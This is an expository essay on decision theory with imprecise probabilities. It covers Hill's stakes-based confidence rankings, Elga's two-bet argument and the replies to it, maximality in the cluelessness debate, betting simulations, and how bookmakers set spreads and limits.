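Whenever B is one of the two options, she could lose 2,000, so she uses a range of 0.40 to 0.80. B is then worth 440 in the worst case, less than A's 500 but more than C's 400. When she compares A with C, she has nothing to lose and uses 0.60, so C is worth 600. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Hill shows that she can avoid circular preferences like these only by giving each option its own level of stakes. C is then worth 600 in every comparison, and she ranks C first, A second and B last.

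### Splitting a large bet

At a price of 0.50, the agent in the worked bet refuses to spend 1,000 dollars but will spend 10. Suppose a bookmaker offers her a hundred 10-dollar bets, one after another. If she judges each bet on its own, she accepts them all and ends up with the 2,000 contracts she would have refused to buy all at once.

The closest Hill comes to a reply is the case of an agent who would always like to add a 10-dollar bet to her portfolio, whatever it already contains. If her preferences were transitive, she would also have to want a thousand such bets at once. Hill thinks she may reasonably have no preference about that, and so weakens transitivity. In the weaker version, a chain of preferences implies a preference between its first and last options only if every preference in the chain would hold at the stakes involved in comparing those two options. Armendt, in *Pragmatic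 Interests and Imprecise Belief*, describes a similar restriction in Nau's theory, which guarantees transitivity only if the stakes shrink in proportion to the length of the chain. For the guarantee to cover a hundred bets, each would have to be for 10 cents.

This makes her preferences consistent, but it doesn't stop the bookmaker, because someone who will add the bet to any portfolio will keep adding it.

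She can protect herself by counting the contracts she already holds. After the first bet, she is choosing between holding 20 contracts and 40, and with 40 she could lose 20 dollars. At those stakes she has to use 0.45 as her lowest probability, which gives 40 contracts a worst-case expected loss of 2 dollars, so she declines. This works only if the stakes are defined as the worst possible result. If they are defined as the largest difference the choice could make, which suited the farmer, every bet is a 10-dollar decision. She then buys all hundred contracts, and the bookmaker can exploit her.

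She also has to choose which decisions to count together. If she adds up every risk she takes in her life, all her choices have high stakes, and she is back to betting on the worst case in one wide range. Bets on the same event clearly belong together, but it is less clear whether a government should treat a hundred small projects as one decision because they all rely on the same rainfall forecast. Hill's theory doesn't settle this because it takes the definition of stakes as given.

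By splitting a bet, the bookmaker can get the agent to risk more than she would like, but cannot make a Dutch book against her, meaning a set of bets that loses money in every outcome. A probability of 0.60 lies in all three of her ranges, and at that probability every bet she accepts has a positive expected profit. Any combination of these bets therefore has a positive expected profit too, so it must make money in at least one outcome. Hill proves that confidence rankings in general rule out a Dutch book.

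### Keeping facts apart from values

If the stakes determine which probabilities an agent uses, her wishes may seem to influence her beliefs. In Armendt's example, a student asks you where in an essay Ramsey mentions unwholesome yellow toadstools, and you say it is in the last section. Then a radio station offers you an overseas holiday for answering the same question, and you start to wonder. Either your belief has become weaker or you are only more careful about acting on it. According to Armendt, Nau's theory implies that the belief itself becomes less precise when more is at stake. The philosopher James Joyce holds that a rational belief responds only to evidence, and that any adjustment for the decision at hand is part of deliberation.

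Hill replies that the belief is the whole confidence ranking. The stakes don't change the ranking, only which part of it the agent relies on. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same ranking for the unsampled urn and differ only in how cautious they are. Each considers a bet on black with a billion dollars at stake. Ann uses the range from 0 to 1 for the probability of black, and Bob uses 0.25 to 0.75. Like Bob, Ann believes that the probability is at least 0.25, but she isn't willing to risk so much on that belief.

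An observer could in principle detect this from their choices. As the stakes rise, both stop relying on their less certain judgements in the same order, but Ann stops sooner. Hill proves that if two agents have the same utility function and confidence ranking, one is more averse to ambiguity exactly when her cautiousness coefficient always gives a set at least as large as the other's. Hill's model therefore separates belief from caution, which the ordinary maxmin rule does not do. But the observer has to know how Ann and Bob measure stakes and see them choose at many different levels.

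### Climate policy

For public decisions, Hill wants scientists to provide the confidence ranking and policy makers to decide how cautious to be. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already reports many findings in a suitable form. In a research seminar, *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (2025), Hill used the IPCC's 2021 statements about climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The best estimate is 3°C.

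| Climate sensitivity | IPCC's wording | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 4°C | likely | at least 66% | high |
| Above 1.5°C | virtually certain | at least 99% | high |
| Below 5°C | very likely | at least 90% | medium |

The confidence levels reflect the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. A statement the panel holds with high confidence also counts as held with medium confidence, so all three statements apply at the medium level and only the first two at the high level.

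Suppose a region can spend 20 million dollars on flood defences that will prevent 100 million dollars of damage if climate sensitivity is above 5°C and are useless otherwise. At medium confidence, the probability of needing them is at most 0.10, so the worst-case expected damage is 10 million and the region does not build. At high confidence, the region can no longer use the statement about 5°C, and the other two statements allow a probability of up to 0.34. The worst-case expected damage rises to 34 million, so the region builds. The officials choose the confidence level according to the stakes and don't have to dispute the scientists' figures.

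The philosopher John Broome, whom Hill quotes, thinks that policy makers should instead keep to expected value and do their best with whatever probabilities they have. On this view, if the region's best guess was a probability of 0.05, it would not build, however high it considered the stakes.

Hill developed the climate application with Richard Bradley and Casey Helgeson. A web tool converts such statements into ranges for each level of confidence and detects contradictions. Hill recommends that scientists report findings at several confidence levels and ask policy makers which ones they need. The IPCC's 2010 guidance limits low-confidence findings to areas of major concern, so an official making a minor decision lacks the rough estimates that Hill's rule would allow.

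The same guidance shows why facts and values are harder to separate in practice. It allows authors to assign different confidence levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement, so cautious scientists may write "medium" where bolder ones would write "high". An official who sees only the label can't tell how cautious the scientists were. The guidance also mentions evidence that readers interpret words such as "likely" differently when the possible consequences seem more serious. An official who reads the words this way and also demands high confidence has allowed for the stakes twice.

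Hill's seminar also used confidence to combine the opinions of experts with different specialities. Laura gives a probability of 0.9 that a rise in interest rates will have little effect on the labour market and 0.1 that it will have little effect on real estate. Ray's probabilities are the reverse. Each gives a probability of 0.09 that it will have little effect on both markets. A plain average of their opinions gives 0.5 for each market and keeps the 0.09. If Laura is more confident about labour and Ray about real estate, Hill's method gives more weight to their opinions on those markets, which moves both probabilities towards 0.9. If each reached 0.9, the probability of little effect on both markets would have to be at least 0.8, even though Laura and Ray agreed on 0.09.

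## Whether declining bets gives up sure gains

An agent with a range of probabilities for an event may refuse both to bet on it and to bet against it. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that such an agent will sometimes turn down a guaranteed gain, and concludes that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities.

### Elga's two bets

Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. The evidence doesn't seem to favour 54 percent over 18 or 91, and many philosophers think the right response is a range, such as 10 to 80 percent.

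Suppose an agent has this range for rain tomorrow, and somebody offers her two bets, one immediately after the other.

| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected gain at probability p | From p = 0.10 to p = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | 15 − 25p | $12.50 down to −$5 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | 25p − 10 | −$7.50 up to $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 | 5 | $5 throughout |

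Taking Bet A is the same as selling 25 contracts on rain at 0.60, and taking Bet B is the same as buying 25 at 0.40. Anyone who takes both bets makes 20 cents per contract whether or not it rains.

An agent with a precise probability p always takes at least one of the bets. Their expected gains add up to 5 dollars at every p, so at least one bet has an expected gain of 2.50 or more. She takes Bet A if p is below 0.60 and Bet B if p is above 0.40, so she takes both only when p is between 0.40 and 0.60. At 0.70, she takes only Bet B and loses 10 dollars if it stays dry.

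The agent with the range of probabilities may refuse both bets. If she judges each bet separately by its worst case, Bet A is worth −5 dollars and Bet B is worth −7.50. She ends up with nothing, although taking both would have earned her 5 dollars whether or not it rained. She hasn't lost anything, so this is not a Dutch book. Elga assumes that she knows from the start that both offers are coming, that her opinion about rain doesn't change between them, and that she values money in proportion to its amount. Under these conditions he considers refusing both plainly irrational, though he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

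### Packages, plans and looking ahead

Some people disagree. According to Elga, the philosopher Isaac Levi saw no obligation to use the same probability in both decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet, and replied that cowards may be rational. Declining both bets is easiest to defend when the agent doesn't know that a second offer is coming, because she then never has the option of a sure 5 dollars. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, also grants Sarah Moss's point that refusing both bets can be reasonable for someone who has changed her mind between them. Elga's conditions exclude both the unexpected second offer and the change of mind.

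Another reply is to judge the two bets as a package. Accepting both is worth 5 dollars at every probability and refusing both is worth nothing, so Sally may refuse either bet but not both. Elga objects that this makes her past choices matter when they shouldn't. If Sally has refused Bet A and is now considering Bet B, she has the same beliefs and faces the same possible gains and losses as she would if she had only ever been offered Bet B. She cares only about money in both cases, so he thinks the same choices must be rational in both.

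He makes the same objection to the idea that Sally should plan to accept Bet B when she refuses Bet A. If she loses nothing by breaking the plan, he sees no more reason to keep it than to follow a rule against breaking mirrors. He also argues that refusing Bet A can't change her beliefs, for instance by narrowing her range to 0.60 to 0.80, any more than putting on a rain poncho can make her confident of rain.

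She could also bet as if her probability were 0.45, the midpoint of her range, and accept both bets. But she would then have to set a price of exactly 45 dollars on a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains. Elga finds it strange that she should have an exact price when her evidence is too vague to give her an exact probability.

Several philosophers have made a better reply, which Mahtani sets out in detail. The agent can keep the maxmin rule, judge her whole position by its worst case, and work out in advance what she will do about Bet B.

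| | Worst case if she takes Bet B | Worst case if she refuses Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| She has taken Bet A | $5 | −$5 |
| She has refused Bet A | −$7.50 | $0 |

She will take Bet B if she takes Bet A and refuse it if she refuses Bet A. Her first decision is therefore between 5 dollars and nothing, so she takes both bets. Elga conceded this in a 2012 correction to his article, although he has other objections to the maxmin rule.

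This reply also avoids the objection about Sally, because both Sallys hold no bets and both refuse Bet B. But the bets an agent already holds do make a difference. An agent who holds Bet A would pay up to 80 cents each to buy the 25 contracts back, while an agent with no bets would pay at most 10. The blog post *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* compares such bets to boots. A left boot alone is worth much less than half a pair, but it is worth a lot to somebody who has the right one. If a shop offers you the left boot and then the right, each for 40 percent of what a pair is worth to you, you should buy both, as long as you know the second offer is coming.

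### Whether she can predict her own bets

Mahtani thinks this reply misdescribes the people it is supposed to defend. If you could buy a contract that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday next New Year's Day, you would buy it for 1 cent and refuse it at 99, but at 45 cents you might waver. You would then decide on a whim, and with the same evidence and preferences you could easily have decided the other way. You might waver similarly if you glimpsed a jar of sweets and had to say whether it held at least 150. If the contract were on a fair coin, you would waver only at exactly 50 cents.

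Mahtani considers this instability the typical sign of an imprecise probability. After refusing Bet A, the agent can buy contracts at 0.40, but that price is inside her probability range, so she can't tell in advance whether she will buy them. She therefore can't treat the first decision as a choice between 5 dollars and nothing.

A person's choices can also be unstable over time. In another of Mahtani's examples, a bookmaker offers contracts at 0.50 and 0.51 at ten o'clock, loses the betting slips, and makes the same offers again five minutes later. A reasonable person might buy both the first time and neither the second time. This is inconsistent with the idea that choices narrow beliefs, because buying at 0.51 would have removed every lower probability from her range. It is consistent with the package and planning replies if they apply only to some series of choices, but their defenders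 must then explain why Elga's bets form such a series and the bookmaker's don't.

Elga's own view also has a drawback. If rational people always have precise probabilities and bet accordingly, almost everyone who wavers over a bet on the weather is irrational. Mahtani adds that this would have to be irrationality in the everyday sense, since refusing both of Elga's bets is simply stupid.

Mahtani's argument holds for people who decide on a whim, but an agent who has adopted the maxmin rule doesn't decide that way. Such an agent can predict what she will do about Bet B even if the ends of her probability range are vague, because any range that starts below 0.40 and ends above 0.60 leads to the same choices in the table.

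### When the size of the bet can vary

Elga's agent has to take 25 contracts or none. If she can choose the number, she never refuses both offers under the proportional rule. Her edge is p̂ − 0.40 when she buys and 0.60 − p̂ when she sells. The two add up to 0.20, so at least one is 0.10 or more, and she trades at least κ/10 contracts.

For example, an agent with κ = 100 and an estimate of 0.45 sells 15 contracts at 0.60. When the rule is derived from a quadratic penalty, it determines the total number of contracts she wants to hold, which is 5 at a price of 0.40. Since she is short 15, she buys 20 at that price. She has received 9 dollars, paid 8, and holds 5 contracts, so she gains 6 dollars if it rains and 1 dollar if it doesn't.

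Smaller bets don't help in this way if the agent has a no-bet zone from 0.10 to 0.80, because without looking ahead she refuses even a single contract at either price. She can miss a larger sure gain when the zone is wider. If someone offered to sell to her at 0.11 and buy from her at 0.79, she could miss a sure gain of 68 cents per contract. With a zone from 0.45 to 0.65, she can miss at most 20 cents.

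An agent with precise probabilities can also refuse both bets if their size is fixed. Suppose a Kelly bettor has 25 dollars and a probability of exactly 0.50. Either bet would leave her with 40 dollars or 15, with equal chances. Since 40 × 15 = 600 is less than 25² = 625, her expected log wealth would fall. She therefore refuses each bet when she considers it alone, and has to look ahead to collect the sure 5 dollars from taking both. Elga avoids this case by assuming that the agent values money in proportion to its amount, and notes that his examples could be adapted to other utility scales. So precise probabilities prevent the mistake of refusing both bets only if the value of one bet doesn't depend on the others the agent holds.

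Elga could say that the proportional rule passes his test only by conceding his point. For very small bets, its user acts exactly as if she had a precise probability. So does an agent whose range of probabilities shrinks to a single number as the stakes fall. Anyone who thinks the evidence doesn't fix a fair price even for a one-cent bet needs a no-bet zone, and has to look ahead to avoid turning down a sure gain.

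### What maximality permits

Many defenders of imprecise probabilities prefer maximality, a more permissive rule than maxmin. Under maximality, an agent prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in her set. She may choose any option unless she prefers another to it, so she is free to take or refuse each of Elga's bets. Since the rule doesn't determine what she will do about Bet B, she can't reason backwards from that choice. But if she applies maximality to all four combinations of choices, she may choose any of them except refusing both bets.

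Maximality has been central to a recent debate about how well people can foresee the distant consequences of trying to do good. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that evidence and principles such as simplicity can only narrow a probability to a range, and that picking one number from that range is arbitrary. Weighting the numbers in the range doesn't help, because the weights would also be arbitrary and would average out to a single probability. In DiGiovanni's example, the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe is between 0.45 and 0.65. Maximality then permits supporting the pause, opposing it or doing neither. DiGiovanni accepts this and suggests that people can decide on other grounds, such as moral duties that don't depend on long-run consequences.

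The 2026 essay *A note against the maximality rule* objects that only the ends of the range affect the decision. An agent whose range runs from 0.45 to 0.65 acts as if she had considered only those two numbers. The essay adds that she might as well assign a probability of exactly 0.5.

The objection about the ends is correct, but the comparison with even chances is wrong. At a price of 0.50, an agent with a probability of 0.50 and one with a range of 0.45 to 0.65 are both free to buy, sell or abstain. If the price falls to 0.49, the precise agent has to buy. The agent with the range doesn't have to buy until the price falls below 0.45, or sell until it rises above 0.65. Because her range isn't centered on 0.50, the price has to move further from 0.50 to make her sell than to make her buy.

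The essay was selected for *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an event on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as they can. According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, the judges, including DiGiovanni, received 76 essays. They awarded several prizes but did not award the largest, of up to 50,000 dollars, because the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds.

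One of the winning essays argued that maximality permits options that are not the best under any probability in the set. Elga's bets illustrate this if the agent may take at most one of them. At every probability, either Bet A or Bet B is worth at least 2.50 dollars, so refusing is never best. But neither bet is better than refusing under all the probabilities from 0.10 to 0.80, so maximality permits her to refuse. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets is worth 2.50 dollars at every probability, so if the coin toss counts as an option, maximality rules out refusing.

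Excluding such options may still leave many others. One judge noted that an option can be best under one probability and terrible under another, and was reluctant to let such weak support outweigh other moral views. The judge also doubted that people with imprecise probabilities must prefer to randomize.

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to how abruptly maximality changes its verdict. If an agent's probability range is 0.51 to 0.65, she must buy at a price of 0.50, but if it is 0.49 to 0.65, she may do anything. Vinding would rather preference came in degrees. One possible measure takes each option's range of expected values, subtracts one midpoint from the other, and divides by half the combined width of the two ranges. For buying compared with abstaining, the measure falls only from 1.14 to 0.88 when the bottom of the probability range drops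 from 0.51 to 0.49.

A judge objected that this measure can reverse a preference when the same background consequences are added to both options. Vinding gave an example with four probability distributions, under which a background prospect Z is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1.

| Option | Expected value under each distribution | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
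| A and Z | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B and Z | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

The measure favours A over B, but it favours B over A when Z is added to both, although Z adds the same amount to each under each distribution. Vinding doubts that this is a defect, since the background changes the range of what each choice might be worth, and the reversal happens only where maximality ranks neither option above the other. But a bettor who followed the measure could change her mind about a bet because of something the bet doesn't affect.

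### Refusing to bet and failing to learn

*The Learning Trap* (2026), which Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote for the same competition, uses simulations to test how much agents lose by being imprecise. Each agent made 500 choices among ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth zero. It saw a noisy result whenever it tried a project. Over 300 runs, a precise Bayesian earned about 661 on average. An imprecise agent that picked at random among the options maximality permits earned about 670, a statistically indistinguishable result. Another imprecise agent tried a project only if its worst case was better than zero. It earned nothing, because every project's range included negative values at the start and the agent never gathered the data to narrow those ranges.

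The precise agent also chose partly at random, by drawing a value for each project from its beliefs and acting on the draws. Both successful agents therefore explored, and precision itself made no visible difference. In another simulation, where an agent chose once between two actions and never saw the results, a precise best guess based on uninformative evidence did no better than a coin toss.

The essay concludes that people who are unsure about the far future should act and learn. In its third model, if exploring an unfamiliar field goes badly, the agent loses 50 times what a familiar field yields per period, and if it goes well, the yield doubles. With 500 periods ahead, exploring is better if the chance of success is above 0.09, so an agent who puts that chance between 0.15 and 0.90 should explore under maximality too. DiGiovanni replied that nobody knows how many periods there will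 be, and that discovering some new considerations does not mean discovering all those that matter. DiGiovanni also denied ever recommending inaction as a default.

### Precise and imprecise bettors on the same coin

*Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, describes a more systematic comparison. Computer players see four tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and may then bet on a fifth. A random number δ between 0 and 1 sets the prices. A player can buy one contract on heads at δ, buy one on tails at 1 − δ, or abstain. Each test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, whose chance of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The players remember every toss.

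The precise player starts with a flat prior, so after h heads in n tosses its probability of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The imprecise players have a set of priors, ranging from biased towards heads to biased towards tails, and use nine different decision rules. None of them ever earned a higher average profit than the precise player, which clearly beat them all when the coin was strongly biased. The precise player was also the best at avoiding a net loss. Players that abstained under uncertainty missed early winnings that would have helped offset later losses.

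*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what goes wrong. The coin lands heads with probability 0.90, and the players have seen 8 heads in 9 tosses. The precise player's probability of heads is 0.82, so it buys heads at 0.70. The imprecise player's probability of heads ranges from 0.08 to 0.98. It uses the most successful of the imprecise rules, a version of α-maxmin that gives the best case three quarters of the weight. By that rule, a contract on heads is worth 6 cents more than it costs and one on tails 39 cents more, so the imprecise player bets on tails and loses 20 cents on average.

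This player learns slowly because each prior in its set counts as much as 100 earlier tosses, while the flat prior counts as much as 2. The width of its range after n tosses is 98/(100 + n), which is 0.49 after 100 tosses and doesn't reach 0.10 until 880. A precise player could learn just as slowly. If its prior were equivalent to 50 heads and 50 tails, its probability of heads after the same nine tosses would be 0.53, and it would make the same losing bet on tails. An imprecise player whose priors counted for fewer tosses, and whose range started at 1/3 to 2/3, would have a range of 0.75 to 0.83 and would buy heads under any of the rules discussed here. Peden and colleagues agree that such a player would do better, but say that its narrow starting range would misrepresent how little it knows. They call this trade-off the ambiguity dilemma.

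The game also leaves out the best reasons for refusing a bet. The computer draws the price at random, so players never bet against someone who knows more than they do. They always have enough money to bet, and each bet is for one contract, so they can't go broke or bet less when they are unsure. They also see every toss whether they bet or not. The results therefore show that slow learning loses money when good data are available without betting, but not how a no-bet zone would perform in a market with better-informed traders.

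### Faster learning with Alpha Cut

If slow updating is the problem, a faster method might solve it. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) tried an alternative way of combining evidence that gives ranges at least as narrow from the same starting beliefs, but the dilemma remained. The 2025 study tested Alpha Cut, a rule that keeps a distribution only if the probability it gave the evidence is at least α times the highest probability that any distribution in the set gave it.

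Alpha Cut addresses a weakness of imprecise updating. If an agent's set contains every probability from 0 to 1, including dogmatic ones that no evidence can change, her range stays at 0 to 1 even after 100 heads in a row. Alpha Cut lets her learn from such a start, but with α set at 0.75, its user did no better in the betting game than the ordinary imprecise player. The rule raises the lower probability of heads to at least three quarters of the upper one, and does the same for tails when the player considers betting on tails. After 8 heads in 9 tosses, the range is 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.69 to 0.92 for tails. The two increases offset each other, and the player still bets on tails at the prices in the example.

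These ranges also contradict each other, which exposes the player to a sure loss. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the lower probability is 0.74 for heads and 0.72 for tails. If each contract costs 60 cents, the player buys both, pays $1.20 and gets back $1. (Peden and colleagues calculate the expected gain on tails as if that contract cost 40 cents, but the conclusion holds at 60 cents because both lower probabilities are above 0.60.) This player loses money, whereas Elga's agent only misses a gain. The player could avoid the loss by taking account of earlier bets, but would then have to remember them, which a precise Bayesian doesn't need to do.

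Alpha Cut can also change the player's range too much after a single toss and too little after many. If the player starts with the full range of 0 to 1, one head narrows it to 0.75 to 1, which excludes a fair coin, and another 199 heads in a row change nothing. By then, the flat-prior player's probability of heads would be 0.995.

Peden and colleagues prefer a method they call Calibration, which in this game takes its range from a confidence interval. In an earlier study, a Calibration player that started from the full range of 0 to 1 matched the flat-prior player. It used a significance level of 0.5, far looser than scientists would accept, and the same optimistic weighting of best and worst cases. Calibration can also lead to a Dutch book over a series of decisions unless the agent judges the series as a whole. Peden and colleagues have not found a method that represents ignorance, learns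 quickly and avoids Dutch books, or proved that none exists.

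## What a bet's size reveals about belief

Suppose a bettor thinks a contract is worth 50 cents and can buy it at 40, but buys only 100 contracts. Her belief may be imprecise. The same may be true of someone who won't trade at any price between 45 and 65 cents. But a person with a precise probability could act in either way because she dislikes risk, has little money, already has a stake in the event, or fears that her opponent knows more than she does.

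### A bookmaker's two prices

The bookmaker of Aldous and Bruss leaves a gap between two prices even when certain of the true probability p. As before, the gamblers follow the proportional rule, and their estimates are spread evenly within a distance L of p. If the bookmaker sells contracts at p + y and buys them at p − y, only gamblers with estimates above p + y buy. Their number is proportional to L − y, and so is the average number of contracts each of them wants. The bookmaker therefore sells a number proportional to (L − y)² and earns y on each, for a profit proportional to

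y(L − y)².

This is highest at y = L/3. With L = 0.15 and p = 0.50, the bookmaker sells at 0.55 and buys at 0.45 despite being certain of the probability. The gap is a monopolist's markup, since gamblers in the model have nowhere else to bet.

Now suppose the bookmaker centres the prices on an estimate with an RMS error of σ. If the errors are symmetric, the average profit is proportional to

y(L − y)² − (2L − 3y)σ².

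The second term is the profit lost to error. It shrinks as the gap widens, which is why the best half-gap grew from 0.05 to 0.06 in the earlier example with σ = 0.03. Even with the wider gap, error reduces profit by about 24 percent. If the gamblers' κ's add up to 100,000, the bookmaker earns 167 dollars without error and 126 dollars with it. The bookmaker would have earned 122 dollars with the half-gap left at 0.05, so widening it recovers only about 4 of the 45 dollars lost to error.

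An observer who sees prices of 0.44 and 0.56 can't work out σ from them. They are the best prices for a bookmaker with an error of 0.03 when L is 0.15, and also for one with no error when L is 0.18.

The midpoint of the two prices is no safer a guide to belief. If the gamblers' estimates centre on g instead of p, a bookmaker who knows both numbers should centre the prices on (2p + g)/3. Suppose p is 0.50, g is 0.56 and L is still 0.15. The best prices are then 0.47 and 0.57, with a midpoint of 0.52. The bookmaker sells about 3,270 contracts and buys only 600, and expects to earn 247 dollars, 48 percent more than when the gamblers are right on average. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for gamblers who follow the Kelly rule. It shows that the most profitable prices must depart from the bookmaker's own belief, and that profit grows as bettors disagree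 more.

Competition also affects the gap. *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* (Whelan and Hegarty, 2026) explains bookmakers' odds by how sensitive customers are to price, as economists explain other firms' prices. Customers who readily switch to a rival get better odds, whatever the bookmaker believes about the match.

### Bookmakers who take sides

Many people think bookmakers try to attract equal money on both sides, so that the losers pay the winners and the bookmaker keeps a commission. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, tested this on American football. Football bets usually involve a point spread. A bet on a 3-point favourite, for example, wins only if the team wins by more than 3 points. A bettor typically risks 110 dollars to win 100, so must win 52.4 percent of bets to break even.

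Levitt studied 19,770 picks that 285 people made in an online bookmaker's contest during the 2001–02 season. In the median game, almost two thirds of the picks were on the same team. Favourites playing away drew 68 percent of the picks in their games, but those picks won only 47.8 percent of the time. The bookmaker could easily have predicted this imbalance and corrected it by moving the spread. Levitt concludes that bookmakers set slightly unfair spreads on purpose, because bettors like favourites enough to back them anyway. By his estimate, this raises gross profit per bet by 23 percent, from 5 dollars to 6.16. It adds little risk, since gains and losses mostly cancel out over about 250 games a season.

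The contest picks differed from ordinary bets because every pick counted the same and most of the prize money went to the top scorer, which gave contestants a reason to choose unpopular teams. Rich bettors outside the contest may have bet the other way and balanced the bookmaker's position. In *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market*, Paul and Weinbach avoid some of these problems by using actual bets on basketball at four bookmakers. They also find that favourites receive a disproportionate share of the bets, and that this share grows with the point spread.

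The spreads on away favourites are harder to explain as a deliberate strategy. Over 21 seasons these teams beat the spread only 46.7 percent of the time, so anyone who always bet against them would have made a profit. A bookmaker shouldn't leave such a simple rule profitable unless it can turn away the bettors who use it.

Risk aversion doesn't explain bookmakers' prices well either. *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* finds that illegal bookmakers in the United States took on substantial financial risk even though they could have hedged it cheaply.

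### Betting limits

A bookmaker presumably accepts larger bets at a price as it becomes surer of that price, as Nau's agent does when she gives a betting rate more confidence weight. *Limit and vig*, a web page for bettors, describes this as general practice. The bookmaker Pinnacle's published limits fit this pattern. According to its *When are NBA limits and odds available?* (2016), a customer could bet at most 5,000 dollars on a basketball point spread when betting opened the day before a game, and 20,000 dollars by the next morning.

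However, a limit can rise for other reasons. More people bet as a game approaches, so a large bet is easier to offset, and there is less news left for a customer to hear before the bookmaker does. Prices also don't always become more accurate as the game gets closer. *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* followed the odds on 3,681 baseball games at four bookmakers and found that, for weekend day games, the forecasts at the start of play were significantly worse than those 90 minutes earlier.

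Limits also depend on the customer. *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets* (Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues) repeats a newspaper's account of a woman who lost 23,000 pounds on horse races in one day at the bookmaker Bet365, which then raised her maximum bet. The next day she won 47,000 pounds, and Bet365 cut her maximum to 1 pound, evidently because it had changed its mind about her rather than about the horses. *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports that the state regulator collected data from bookmakers and found that they lowered limits for customers who tended to win and raised them for customers who lost. At an earlier meeting of the Massachusetts Gaming Commission (2024), the professional gambler Jack Andrews said that one company identifies winning customers partly by whether they regularly get better odds than those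 on offer just before the event.

Grant and colleagues distinguish bookmakers who take positions from those who balance their books. Ladbrokes, which takes positions, changed its odds in 12 percent of the intervals between observations on the last day before a match. SBOBet, which balances its books, did so in 77 percent. Bookmakers who take positions restrict skilled customers, while those who balance their books accept them and learn from their bets. CBS Sports reports that another bookmaker, Prime, also accepts skilled customers and uses their large early bets to find its weak prices.

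There is therefore good evidence that bookmakers adjust limits to the customer, but not that they raise limits because they are surer of a price. To show that confidence raises limits, a study would have to measure the bookmaker's confidence separately from the limits and compare the same customer's limits at times of similar betting volume.

### A precise bettor with a better-informed opponent

An ordinary bettor can also refuse to trade for fear that the other side is better informed. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, proves that this can happen even if everyone has precise probabilities. In the model, two people start with different probabilities for an event, and each knows the other's. Each then sees a private signal. A third party names a price, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept.

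In his main example, the signal s is a number between 0 and 1. Its density is 2s if the event happens and 2(1 − s) if it doesn't, so high signals favour the event and a signal of 0.5 is neutral. Suppose the buyer starts at 0.90, the seller starts at 0.50, and the buyer sees the neutral signal. Her estimate is still 0.90, but she won't pay more than 0.75. At that price, the seller accepts only if his signal is below 0.5, which has a probability of 1/4 if the event happens and 3/4 if it doesn't. His acceptance therefore divides her odds by three, from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75. She won't sell to him at any price, because he started out less optimistic and would buy only if he had very good news. Her no-bet zone therefore runs from 0.75 to 1, although her probability is exactly 0.90.

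With these signals, two people bet only if the buyer's initial odds are more than four times the seller's. If one starts at a probability of 0.75 and the other at 0.50, their odds differ by a factor of only three, so they don't bet at any price or after any signals, and an observer might think both are maxmin agents.

The result depends on signals that vary smoothly. In another of Morris's examples, each person sees only "good" or "bad" news, which is right two thirds of the time, and a lower price can make the buyer less willing to buy. The buyer starts with a probability of 5/6 and the seller with 1/2. At a price of 0.70, the seller would accept after either kind of news, so a buyer with bad news learns nothing from his acceptance and buys. At 0.60, he accepts only if his news is bad, so his acceptance lowers her probability to 5/9, or 0.556. She therefore refuses 0.60 but accepts 0.55.

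Learning more can also widen the gap. Suppose a bettor gets a better source of information, her opponent knows this, and her latest signal is neutral. He becomes warier of betting with her, so his acceptance is stronger evidence that the bet is bad for her, and she demands better prices to bet either way. Under the maxmin rule, by contrast, more evidence would normally narrow her range of probabilities and therefore her no-bet zone.

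*Imprecise Probability I*, a forum post, even interprets the gap between lower and upper probabilities as a measure of how adversarial a situation is. It gives the example of a stock whose buying and selling prices move apart just before the company reports earnings. The economist Truman Bewley, quoted by Morris, doubts that suspicion explains why people who disagree seldom bet, since people usually seem very fond of their own decisions.

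On betting exchanges, where customers bet with one another, disagreement about probabilities may be enough to explain why some people trade and others don't. Whelan's *Agreeing to Disagree* describes a model in which people who assign different probabilities to an outcome either post an offer, accept someone else's or stay out. Whelan finds that the model closely fits behaviour before matches and early in play, but not later.

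### Money that is worth more if the event happens

A price can also differ from belief because a dollar is worth more to the bettor in one outcome than in the other. Nau calls the probability one would infer from her bets, if she cared only about expected profit, her risk-neutral probability. If an extra dollar is worth m₁ to her when the event happens and m₀ when it doesn't, then her risk-neutral probability π satisfies

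π/(1 − π) = [p̂/(1 − p̂)] × (m₁/m₀).

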